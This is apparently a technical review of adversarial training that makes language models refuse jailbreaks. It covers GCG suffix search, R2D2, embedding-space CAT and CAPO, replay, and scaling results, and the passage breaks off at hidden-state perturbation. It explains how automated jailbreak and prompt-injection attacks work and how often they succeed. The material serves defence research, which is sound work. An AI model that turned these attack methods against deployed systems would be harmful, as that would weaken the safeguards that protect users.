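# Continuous adversarial training against jailbreaks and how far its refusals generalise

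## What the training loop does and how it differs from training on fixed attacks

Continuous adversarial training trains a language model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. An automated attacker searches for inputs that get past the model's refusals, a training run teaches the model to refuse them, and the attacker starts again on the updated model. The method comes from work on image classifiers in the 2010s. It is promising for chat models because it keeps training them on new attacks, and there is no particular reason to expect a model trained on a fixed set of attacks to withstand later ones.

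A language model that has only learned to continue text will answer a request for malware about as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers therefore fine-tune it, meaning they continue its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, describes the result as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model answer such a request anyway.

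*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) sorts jailbreaks into two families. Token-level attacks insert or swap tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, until a harmful answer becomes likely. In prompt-level attacks, a person or another language model rewrites the whole request. People wrote most early jailbreaks by hand, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the shift since then towards automated search. The training loop depends on this automation because a person cannot write new attacks for every training step.

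### Counting successful attacks

Researchers measure attacks by attack success rate. For a harmful behaviour $y$ and $N$ attack inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, Mazeika and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f_T(x_i), y)$$

where $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's reply, cut off after $T$ tokens, and $c$ is a judge model: a classifier that outputs 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not.

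The measured attack success rate depends partly on choices unrelated to the model's safety. With the string-matching metrics of earlier work, changing the generation length $T$ could shift the rate by up to 30%, so Mazeika and colleagues set it at 512 tokens for all evaluations. They also test judges on difficult cases, such as a reply that opens with a refusal and then complies.

Attack success rates also depend on whether a study counts requests or single attempts. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) give their attacker eight tries at each request and count the attack as successful if any try works. If the tries were independent and each had a 10% chance of working, the success rate would be 57% per request but 10% per attempt.

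### The minimax objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, for image classifiers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \underset{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}{\mathbb{E}}\;\Bigl[\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L\bigl(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $x$ an input drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ its correct label. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make to the input. The inner step holds $\theta$ fixed and searches for the change $\delta$ that increases the loss most. The outer step then holds $\delta$ fixed and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss. The inner step runs again after each update, because the worst change for the old parameters may not be the worst for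 the new ones.

This form is attractive because it aims at a whole class of attacks instead of a list of known ones. If the loss is small for the worst $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$, it is small for every $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$. Training can ensure this only if the inner step finds the worst case, or comes close. For images there was good evidence that it does. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps towards higher loss and moves the input back into $\mathcal{S}$ whenever it leaves. For each of a handful of test images, they started it from 100,000 random points, and the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Even so, their best network for small colour photographs classified only 46% of them correctly under the strongest attacks they tried, compared with more than 89% for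 handwritten digits.

Language models complicate both steps. As Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, set out, the attacker no longer wants just any error. It wants one particular harmful reply, $\hat{y}$, and picks the $\delta$ that makes this reply most likely. The outer step then becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat{y})\in\mathcal{D}}\left[\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta) - \log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_u}\left[\log f_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

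The left-hand bracket raises the probability of a safe reply $y$ under attack and lowers that of the harmful reply. The right-hand term trains the model on utility data $\mathcal{D}_u$, which consists of ordinary instructions with good answers. Mazeika and colleagues had found that without such a term the model could start refusing every prompt.

Text differs most from images in the inner step. If the attacker can append a string of tokens to the request, the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, and no known procedure checks them all. R2D2, the training method that accompanied HarmBench, runs a compute-intensive approximate search. In practice, training therefore covers only the attacks that the search can find, which may be far fewer than an outsider can find.

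Fixed-attack training drops the inner step after using it once. It solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x+\delta_0, y)\right], \qquad \delta_0 = \arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta_0, x+\delta, y)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the model before training (or some other model altogether, if the attacks come from a public collection). After the first updates nothing ensures that $\delta_0$ is anywhere near the worst case for $\theta$. The training loss can keep falling while the model learns only to recognise the examples in the set. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe this pattern in a defender that they trained on static attacks: it quickly became almost perfectly harmless on the training attacks, and they read that score as overfitting because it did not carry over to outside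 benchmarks.

### Two meanings of "continuous"

The literature uses "continuous adversarial training" for two different things. Xhonneux and colleagues and Fu and Wang call their training continuous because the attack changes token embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens before processing them. Tokens are discrete, but an embedding can shift by any small amount. The attack adds a vector $\delta_i$ of length at most $\epsilon$ to the embedding of each token in the request, and gradient descent finds a damaging $\delta_i$ far faster than any search over words. Both papers abbreviate the method as CAT.

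OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) uses "continuously" in its everyday sense. Atlas is a web browser with a built-in AI agent, and prompt injection means planting instructions in a page or an email that the agent will read. Prompt injection is closely related to jailbreaking, but the attacker is a third party rather than the user. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find injections that work, trained the agent against them, and described the process as a cycle with no planned end.

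This report uses "continuous adversarial training" for the repeated loop and "embedding-space adversarial training" for the method that shifts embeddings. The two overlap somewhat because embedding-space methods also compute new perturbations as the model changes, though these may not differ much from earlier ones.

### What a loop can refresh

An attack has several layers. From lowest to highest, they are the numerical perturbation, the wording, the strategy behind the wording (such as a fictional frame or a cipher), and the harmful request it carries. A training loop may renew some of these layers and leave the others unchanged.

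Training on fixed attacks does not renew any of these. For example, *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) starts with one jailbreak for each of 200 HarmBench behaviours. An attacker model then makes further attempts until more than 90% of the training behaviours have a jailbreak that works on the undefended model. After that, the pool stays the same whatever the defender learns. Every attack in it is a role-play or an invented scenario, and none uses ciphers or optimised token strings.

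In embedding-space training, Xhonneux and colleagues recompute the perturbation at each step, using ten gradient iterations, but the harmful requests and the one-line refusal that the model has to produce stay the same throughout.

In Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, a single model plays attacker and defender in turn. At every step the attacker rewrites seed requests from a set of 26,000, half harmful and half harmless, and it loses reward if a rewrite turns a harmful seed into a harmless one or the reverse. The wording of the attacks therefore changes during training, and the attacker's strategies can change too because it is also learning, but the set of seed requests stays the same.

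Wang and colleagues deliberately renew the attack strategies. Their attacker receives its own failed attempts, analyses why they failed, and proposes a different approach. The defender stays frozen during the attacker's turn, then trains on the attacks that succeeded. In the first round, fictional scenarios and role-play were the largest group of successful strategies, at about 25%. Against the retrained defender, their share fell below 5%, and technical or neutral-sounding language took their place. *DARWIN* (2026) follows a similar plan for a guardrail, a model that screens for harmful content. Each round adds strategies to a pool, uses the enlarged pool to generate a batch of attacks on the current guardrail, and then trains the guardrail on that batch.

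The harmful requests are the layer that changes least. Wang and colleagues draw theirs from a pool of 4,000, and neither Liu and colleagues nor Xhonneux and colleagues add new ones during training. Even a long training run can therefore provide little evidence about how the model handles kinds of requests that were never in the pool.

How often a training loop refreshes its attacks doesn't determine how much those attacks change. Round-based training pauses a few times to make new attacks. Wang and colleagues used two rounds in their experiments, and an earlier method cited by Mazeika and colleagues used four. Every-step training makes new attacks at each training step. Embedding-space training does this too, but it changes the attacks very little, while two rounds of new strategies may expose the defender to attacks that thousands of small perturbations never come close to.

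Recomputing attacks more often also does not guarantee a better defence, so methods cannot be ranked by how often they do it. *SecPO* (2026) compared six embedding-space set-ups with training on static text attacks, using only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and only prompt injections. Attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time after static training and between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time after embedding-space training.

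### Three questions about the refusals

Refusal generalisation is how far a model's trained refusals extend to attacks and harmful requests that were not in its training, while the model still answers harmless requests. A model can handle one of these three well and another badly.

One test of generalisation is whether the model still refuses a familiar kind of request when an unfamiliar attack carries it. After one round, Wang and colleagues' defender gave way to an average of 0.2% of attacks across six types used in the loop. An adaptive attack, which someone optimises against the finished defender, still succeeded on 96% of requests. That fell to 38% after the second round, so the loop had helped, but the near-zero rate on familiar attacks was a very poor guide to the rate on the adaptive one.

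Another question is whether refusals extend to harmful requests left out of the training data. To test this separately, a researcher has to keep the attacks the same and change the requests. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) does this by applying fixed attack templates to held-out requests. In that test, its method lowered the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 62.6% to zero. The same paper trains a new attacker on 15 harmful requests and reports its success on 85 others. This measures how well the attacker generalises, rather than the model's refusals, so a low success rate could mean that the attacker is weak.

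A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same grammatical style as HarmBench's harmful ones, because a model may learn to refuse that style rather than harmful content. In Liu and colleagues' training, the attacker also wins if it gets the model to refuse a harmless request.

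### An invented example with three attacks

Suppose only three types of attack work on a model. In this invented example, role-play succeeds on 60% of harmful requests, a cipher on 30%, and an optimised suffix (a string of tokens added to the end of the request) on 20%. Suppose too that training against one attack cuts its success rate to 5% and doesn't affect the others. This is a simplification, because real attacks overlap.

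| Stage | Role-play | Cipher | Suffix | Attacker's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| Round 1: train on role-play | 5% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Round 2: train on cipher, with replay | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Round 3: train on suffix, with replay | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Round 3 without replay | 25% | 5% | 5% | 25% |

Fixed-attack training on role-play stops after the first round. In a test with the same attack, the success rate is 5%, a twelfth of what it was before training. But an attacker who can choose the attack will switch to the cipher and succeed 30% of the time, so training has only halved that attacker's success rate. An attacker who can try all three attacks on each request will succeed on between 30% and 55% of requests, depending on how often the attacks work on the same ones.

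*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a gap of this kind in a production model. Prompt injections optimised against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on its adversarially trained successor, Gemini 2.5. When the researchers reran their attack search on Gemini 2.5, the best attack succeeded 53.6% of the time in an email scenario and 94.6% of the time in a calendar scenario. The old and new attacks did not use identical scenarios, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the researchers write that the first test alone would have misled them.

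In the example, a loop would search again after round 1, find that the cipher now works best, and train on it. A third round would train on the suffix. The last two rows of the table differ only in replay, which means keeping earlier attacks in the training mix. Without replay, role-play's success rate rises back to 25% after two rounds of training on other material. A developer who tests only the newest attack would see a 5% success rate and miss this, but the old role-play test, which was misleading after round 1, would catch it. If the relapse had come a round earlier, role-play at 25% would have outranked the suffix at 20%, and the loop would have used its third round to train on role-play again.

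Wang and colleagues deal with forgetting differently. At the end of each round, they train the original defender on the successful attacks instead of continuing to train the latest version.

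## Generating attacks by searching for tokens during training

One way to attack each new version of the defender is to search for strings of tokens that make it comply. Unlike perturbed embeddings, these strings are attacks that a user could type. However, this method is slow, because a full search can take minutes for a single attack and training needs thousands.

### How the search finds a suffix

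The standard method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It adds a suffix to a harmful request and adjusts the suffix until the model is likely to begin its reply with chosen words, usually the opening of a compliant answer. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, write the problem as

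$$\min_{s \in V^m}\; -\log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x \oplus s)$$

where $x$ is the request, $s$ is a suffix of $m$ tokens from the vocabulary $V$, $\oplus$ joins the two, and $\hat{y}$ is the target opening. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens.

GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix. A backward pass through the model computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the suffix tokens, which gives a rough estimate of how much each token swap would lower the loss. GCG uses these estimates to shortlist replacements for each position and draws a batch of single-token swaps from the shortlist. It then runs the model on every candidate, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats.

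Most of the computation goes into testing the candidates. The gradient estimates the effect of very small changes, but replacing a token is a large change, so the estimate is often wrong and each candidate needs its own forward pass. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes to generate one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters, using one A100 graphics processor (GPU). Their training method, R2D2, uses eight attacks at each of 500 steps. A full search for each of those 4,000 attacks would take about 1,300 GPU-hours, or a week on eight GPUs.

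### An early negative result

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, considered that attacks that search for tokens took too much computation to run during fine-tuning. Mazeika and colleagues report that the experiment instead used a fixed set of harmful prompts, without optimising attacks against the model as it changed. The result was negative, and Xhonneux and colleagues cite it as evidence that early adversarial training for language models was ineffective. But because the prompts were fixed, it is weak evidence about whether training on regenerated attacks would work.

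### R2D2

R2D2, short for Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, makes the search affordable by never starting it from scratch if it can avoid doing so. Mazeika and colleagues took the idea from work on faster adversarial training for image classifiers. The procedure keeps a pool of 180 attacks, each paired with the harmful reply that it is meant to produce, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw eight attacks at random from the pool.
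2. Improve each of them with five GCG steps against the current model.
3. Compute the losses on the improved attacks and on a batch of ordinary instructions, then update the model.
4. Every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool to keep the attacks diverse.

Each attack comes up about once every 22 updates on average. Its suffix was optimised against a slightly older version of the model, and the five GCG steps adapt it to the current one. Fu and colleagues use 500 GCG steps for each attack when they test a finished model. R2D2 always refreshes attacks just before the model trains on them, but a refreshed attack may differ from its previous version by only a few tokens.

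Two of the three losses apply to the attacks. For an attack $x_i$ with harmful target $t_i$, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x_i), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\bigl(1 - f_\theta(t_i \mid x_i)\bigr)$$

The toward loss trains the model to answer every attack with one fixed refusal, $t_{\text{refusal}}$. The away loss lowers the probability of the harmful reply that GCG is meant to produce. This loss is 2.3 when that probability is 0.9 but only 0.01 when the probability is 0.01, so it has little effect once the harmful reply is unlikely. The third loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$, is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on UltraChat, a collection of conversations used as utility data. R2D2 minimises the sum of all three.

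The form of the away loss may matter. Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's version in their embedding-space training and found no setting that made a model both robust and useful. They instead used $\log f_\theta(t_i \mid x_i)$, which falls without limit as the harmful reply becomes less likely. This loss tended to dominate training and produce models that refused harmless requests, so they set a cut-off beyond which it has almost no effect.

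Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, in 16 hours on eight A100s. GCG then succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% against Llama 2 13B Chat, the most resistant of the other models. Averaged across all the attacks they tried, however, attacks succeeded less often against both Llama models than against the R2D2 model. R2D2 helped least against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works.

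Xhonneux and colleagues found the same imbalance when they tested the R2D2 model on 40 harmful requests. They compared it with Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model but no adversarial training. GCG's success rate was 75% on Zephyr and zero on the R2D2 model. PAIR's was 87.5% on Zephyr and 60% on the R2D2 model in their results table, although their text gives 40% for the R2D2 model. The R2D2 model also refused more than half of a set of harmless requests, so some of its resistance may come from refusing too readily.

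Mazeika and colleagues show that GCG does not reach a low loss on the R2D2 model at any number of steps they tested. GCG's near-zero success rate therefore shows that the search fails, but a successful suffix may still exist.

### The cost compared with embedding-space training

Xhonneux and colleagues compare R2D2 with two embedding-space methods of their own. CAT uses utility data, while CAPO does without it by penalising departures from the original model's behaviour.

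| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward passes per attack | 2,565 | 10 | 10 |
| Backward passes per attack | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Training steps | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Examples per batch | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| Total passes in training | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per batch update | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Each R2D2 attack runs five GCG steps of 513 forward passes, 512 of them to test candidates, for a total of 2,565. Counting forward and backward passes equally, one R2D2 attack takes 128.5 times as many passes as one embedding attack. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, which would reduce the ratio to about 86.

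The paper claims that embedding-space training needs 299 times less computation overall. This matches the CAPO column, where 165,632,000 divided by 552,960 is about 299.5. In the CAT column, the ratio is about 708.

Both ratios depend on how long R2D2 runs. Xhonneux and colleagues assume 2,000 training steps with 32 attacks each, taking the batch size from R2D2's code repository. Mazeika and colleagues report 500 steps with eight attacks each. The search would then need about 10.3 million passes, which is about 19 times CAPO's total and 44 times CAT's. The reported training time also fits the smaller count better. At 1,567.8 seconds per update, 2,000 updates would take about 870 GPU-hours, but the R2D2 run took 128. Embedding-space training needs much less compute under either assumption, though perhaps by a factor of tens rather than hundreds.

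### Training on short suffixes

Another way to save computation is to search for shorter suffixes. Attackers can still use longer ones, which tend to be more effective, but Fu and colleagues argue that training on suffixes whose length grows in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$ is enough to defend against suffixes of length $M$.

If training on 10-token suffixes gives some level of protection against 30-token suffixes, the relation predicts that training on 20-token suffixes gives similar protection against 120-token suffixes. The training suffix only has to double when the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long. The relation doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, so it doesn't imply that training on 11 tokens, roughly the square root of 120, is enough to stop a 120-token attack.

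The proof concerns a much simpler system than a chat model. A transformer with a single linear attention layer reads $N$ solved examples of a linear regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. The attacker appends $M$ more examples and can shift each of them by a limited distance. For a model trained on $M_{\text{train}}$ shifted examples and tested on $M_{\text{test}}$, the error is at most

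$$C\left(d + \frac{d^2}{N} + \frac{N^2 M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in each example and $C$ is a fixed number that the proof leaves unspecified. The last term is where the square root comes from. The attacker's examples add up, so the squared error they cause grows with $M_{\text{test}}^2$. Training makes the model less sensitive to its examples, and this sensitivity shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/M_{\text{train}}^2$. Squaring it gives the fourth power in the denominator, so the term stays constant as long as $M_{\text{train}}$ grows with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}$.

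The proof assumes that neither suffix is long relative to the original prompt, that each shift can be as large as about $\sqrt{d}$, and that training starts from a particular kind of initial state and continues indefinitely. It also assumes that the model is trained on an upper bound of the adversarial loss rather than the loss itself. The result is a loose upper bound that never falls below $2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$, where $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the examples. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$, a quarter of that. The bound therefore can't show that the trained model remains useful, and the case for applying the relation to chat models depends on experiments.

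For those experiments, Fu and colleagues trained five models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Vicuna, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Each run had 125 training steps, with eight GCG attacks and 56 ordinary instructions per step. Unlike R2D2, the method ran 150 GCG steps for every attack and used no away loss. The training suffixes were 5 to 50 tokens long, and the test suffixes were 5 to 120 tokens long.

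When GCG was also the test attack, its success rate rose with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced attack success by at least 30% in every suffix test, including those with 120 tokens. A run took 12 to 14 hours with 20-token suffixes and 18 to 20 hours with 50-token suffixes. The saving is useful but modest because much of the running time doesn't depend on suffix length.

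The relation was less reliable for suffix attacks that were not part of training. With BEAST, which builds a suffix one token at a time, the correlation was 0.58 on Qwen2.5 but only 0.26 on Llama 3, where it was not statistically significant. Two other attacks showed little correlation on most models because training had already pushed their success rates close to zero.

Longer training suffixes did not give more protection against PAIR, which doesn't use a suffix. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate fell from 84% to 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, but only to 55% after training on 50-token ones. The success rate of DeepInception, a fixed role-play attack, fell from 76% to zero with 20 tokens. Training on suffixes can therefore protect against some very different attacks, but strengthening the training attack does not necessarily increase that protection.

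### How the effect changes with scale

All of these chat models have between 7 and 13 billion parameters, a range too narrow to show much about the effect of scale. Howe and colleagues ran a GCG training loop on a much wider range of sizes, using Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion. To make this possible, they turned the models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam or choosing the less harmful of two conversations. An attack succeeds when it changes a correct label to a wrong one. The results therefore concern robustness in general and may not carry over to refusals.

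In each round, the loop adds 200 new attacks on the current model to a growing pool, then trains the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data, favouring attacks that are recent or cause a high loss. This is a form of replay. The search also increases from 8 to 64 GCG steps over the run, because an attack of fixed strength soon almost never succeeds against the improving model.

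On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds of adversarial training, and further rounds brought it below 5%. The improvement held against a stronger attack with 128 GCG steps. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation in total. Without adversarial training, larger models were not consistently harder to attack.

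Howe and colleagues also tested the trained models on attacks that were absent from training. Robustness to GCG carried over well to BEAST, a weaker attack, at every model size. They then moved the GCG string from the end of the prompt to a point 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the start of the prompt, no model was reliably robust, though this test took so much compute that they ran it on only one training run per model. The robustness gained from training on suffixes seems to depend partly on the attack's position, though somewhat less in larger models.

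More computation helps both attackers and defenders. For each model size, Howe and colleagues plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation used for adversarial training, both on logarithmic scales. The slope was below 1 for every size. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who uses four times as much computation only forces the attacker to use twice as much. Larger models shifted the curves in the defender's favour, and the researchers suggest that defence could eventually require less computation than attack if this trend continues beyond the sizes they tested. They add that finding training attacks with less computation, for example by perturbing a model's internal representations, could change the slopes.

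### Later use of token search

Some later work uses token search for testing but not for training. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) write in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* that generating token-level attacks during training is often impractical. Their method, WARDEN, builds on embedding-space training and gives more weight to the attacks that cause the highest loss. They also apply it to MixAT, a 2025 method by Dékány and colleagues that combines embedding perturbations with some attacks in ordinary text.

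GCG remains a hard test for models trained this way. On Zephyr 7B, Zhang and colleagues found that it succeeded on 77.5% of requests before adversarial training. After CAT, it succeeded on 15% against the published model and 22.5% against their reproduction. Direct requests, human-written jailbreaks and AutoDAN, an automated attack that produces more varied prompts, each succeeded on at most 2.5%. One version of WARDEN lowered GCG's rate to 12.5%. Because GCG takes so much compute, they tested only 40 requests, so the difference between 15% and 12.5% is a single request.

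## Generating attacks by perturbing embeddings and hidden states

Embedding-space adversarial training shifts token embeddings, which avoids a slow search over tokens. But a shifted embedding usually matches no token in the vocabulary, so no user could type it. Xhonneux and colleagues asked in 2024 whether a model that learns to resist these attacks also resists real jailbreaks.

### One CAT update

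CAT, the simpler of their two methods, repeats the following steps:

1. Draw 64 training examples: eight harmful requests and 56 ordinary instructions. Each harmful request $x$ comes with a harmful reply $\hat{y}$, which the attack tries to produce, and a fixed refusal $y$.
2. Look up the embedding of every token in the harmful request.
3. Allow each embedding to move by at most a distance $\epsilon$, set relative to the average length of the model's token embeddings. For Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B the setting is 0.05, or 5% of that average.
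4. Take ten gradient steps that make the harmful reply more likely.
5. Update the model so that it refuses the shifted request and still answers the ordinary instructions. Then discard the shifts.

Each step of the attack changes the shift $\delta_i$ of token $i$ as follows:

$$\delta_i^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Bigl(\delta_i^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_{\delta_i}\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^{t})\bigr)\Bigr)$$

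The sign function keeps the direction of each gradient and ignores its size. If two numbers in an embedding have gradients of 0.002 and −3, the first number rises by $\alpha$ and the second falls by $\alpha$. The operation $\Pi_\epsilon$ shortens any shift longer than $\epsilon$.

The update in step 5 gives a weight of 0.5 to raising the probability of the refusal, 0.5 to lowering the probability of the harmful reply, and 1 to the ordinary instructions. To save memory, Xhonneux and colleagues freeze the model's original weights, store them at 4-bit precision, and train only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the model's layers.

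The attack can shift the representations of tokens in the request but cannot add tokens. A role-play jailbreak may surround the request with several paragraphs of new text. There is no obvious reason why training on small shifts to a short request should prepare a model for this added text.

### CAPO

CAPO replaces CAT's utility data with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty comes from preference optimisation, a family of methods that train a model on pairs of better and worse replies.

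The derivation starts with a model $f$ that earns a reward $r(x,y)$ for its replies and pays for departing from the original model $f_{\theta_0}$:

$$\max_f\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim f}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(f(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,f_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)$$

The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the price of that difference. The best $f$ multiplies the original probability of each reply by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

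$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{f(y\mid x)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every reply to a request. It therefore cancels when one subtracts the reward of the harmful reply from that of the safe one. The difference is $\beta h$, with

$$h = \log\frac{f(y\mid x)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{f(\hat{y}\mid x)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat{y}\mid x)}$$

A positive $h$ means that the trained model favours the safe reply more strongly than the original did. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, so training can push the two replies apart without limit. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets a finite target for $h$ instead, and Xhonneux and colleagues chose it because it overfits less. CAPO is IPO with an attack on the trained model:

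$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}} = \left(\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat{y}\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The paper's equation has a minus sign in front of this square. The sign is correct for DPO's logarithm, but with IPO it would reward the model for missing the target by as much as possible, so training has to minimise the square without the minus sign.

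With $\beta = 0.25$, the setting for Gemma, the target for $h$ is 2. Suppose the original model gives the refusal a log-probability of −6 and the harmful reply −20. Under attack, the current model gives them −7 and −15. Then $h = (-7+6) - (-15+20) = -6$, and the loss is $(-6-2)^2 = 64$. If training changes the log-probabilities to −5 and −21, $h$ is 2 and the loss is zero. Lowering the harmful reply's log-probability further, to −25, would raise $h$ to 6 and the loss to 16.

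The original model always receives the request without the attack. Xhonneux and colleagues found that attacking the original model too made training unstable in the DPO version. CAPO's loss uses only harmful requests, so it does not directly measure how the model responds to harmless ones.

### The 2024 results and a later retest

Xhonneux and colleagues tested five small models on 40 HarmBench requests. The table gives attack success rates before and after training.

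| Model | Method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 12.5% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |
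| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Resistance to shifted embeddings carried over to text attacks. GCG and AutoDAN became much less successful on every model, although neither was used in training. Results against PAIR, which rewrites the whole request, were less consistent. CAT gave no protection against it on Phi-3-mini and little on Mistral.

The attacks seem to produce the gain in robustness. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with the same preference loss but no attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points, or one request in 40. On Phi-3-mini it rose by the same amount. A simple attack can be enough. CAPO with a single large gradient step reduced GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 points for the ten-step version, though it reduced general ability slightly more.

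They also compared how well several versions of Gemma withstood embedding attacks and GCG. The losses under the two attacks had a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075). They do not say how many models they compared, but these figures fit a sample of four, since five models would give a p-value of about 0.001. Four versions of one small model are too few to establish that embedding attacks can stand in for GCG in general, and the comparison doesn't include PAIR.

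A model can appear robust because its gradients mislead the attacker, even though successful attacks exist. To test for this, Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on how far the embeddings could move, and the attack then succeeded on all their models. The gradients could still guide an attack, so the models' resistance within the original limit was probably real.

The comparison with R2D2 has held up less well. In the 2024 paper, PAIR's success rate on Zephyr was 10% against CAT and 40% or 60% against R2D2. In *MixAT* (2025), Dékány, Balauca and colleagues retested the published models and found the opposite order, with PAIR succeeding 42.5% of the time against CAT and 7.5% against R2D2. When they ran the attack on CAT twice more, it succeeded 17.5% and 5% of the time, so a test on 40 requests cannot show which model is better. On 40 harmful requests from another benchmark, XSTest, PAIR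 failed every time against CAT and succeeded 87.5% of the time against R2D2.

### Perturbing hidden states

A model's first layer turns the embeddings into new lists of numbers, called hidden states, and each later layer transforms them again. Latent adversarial training perturbs these hidden states.

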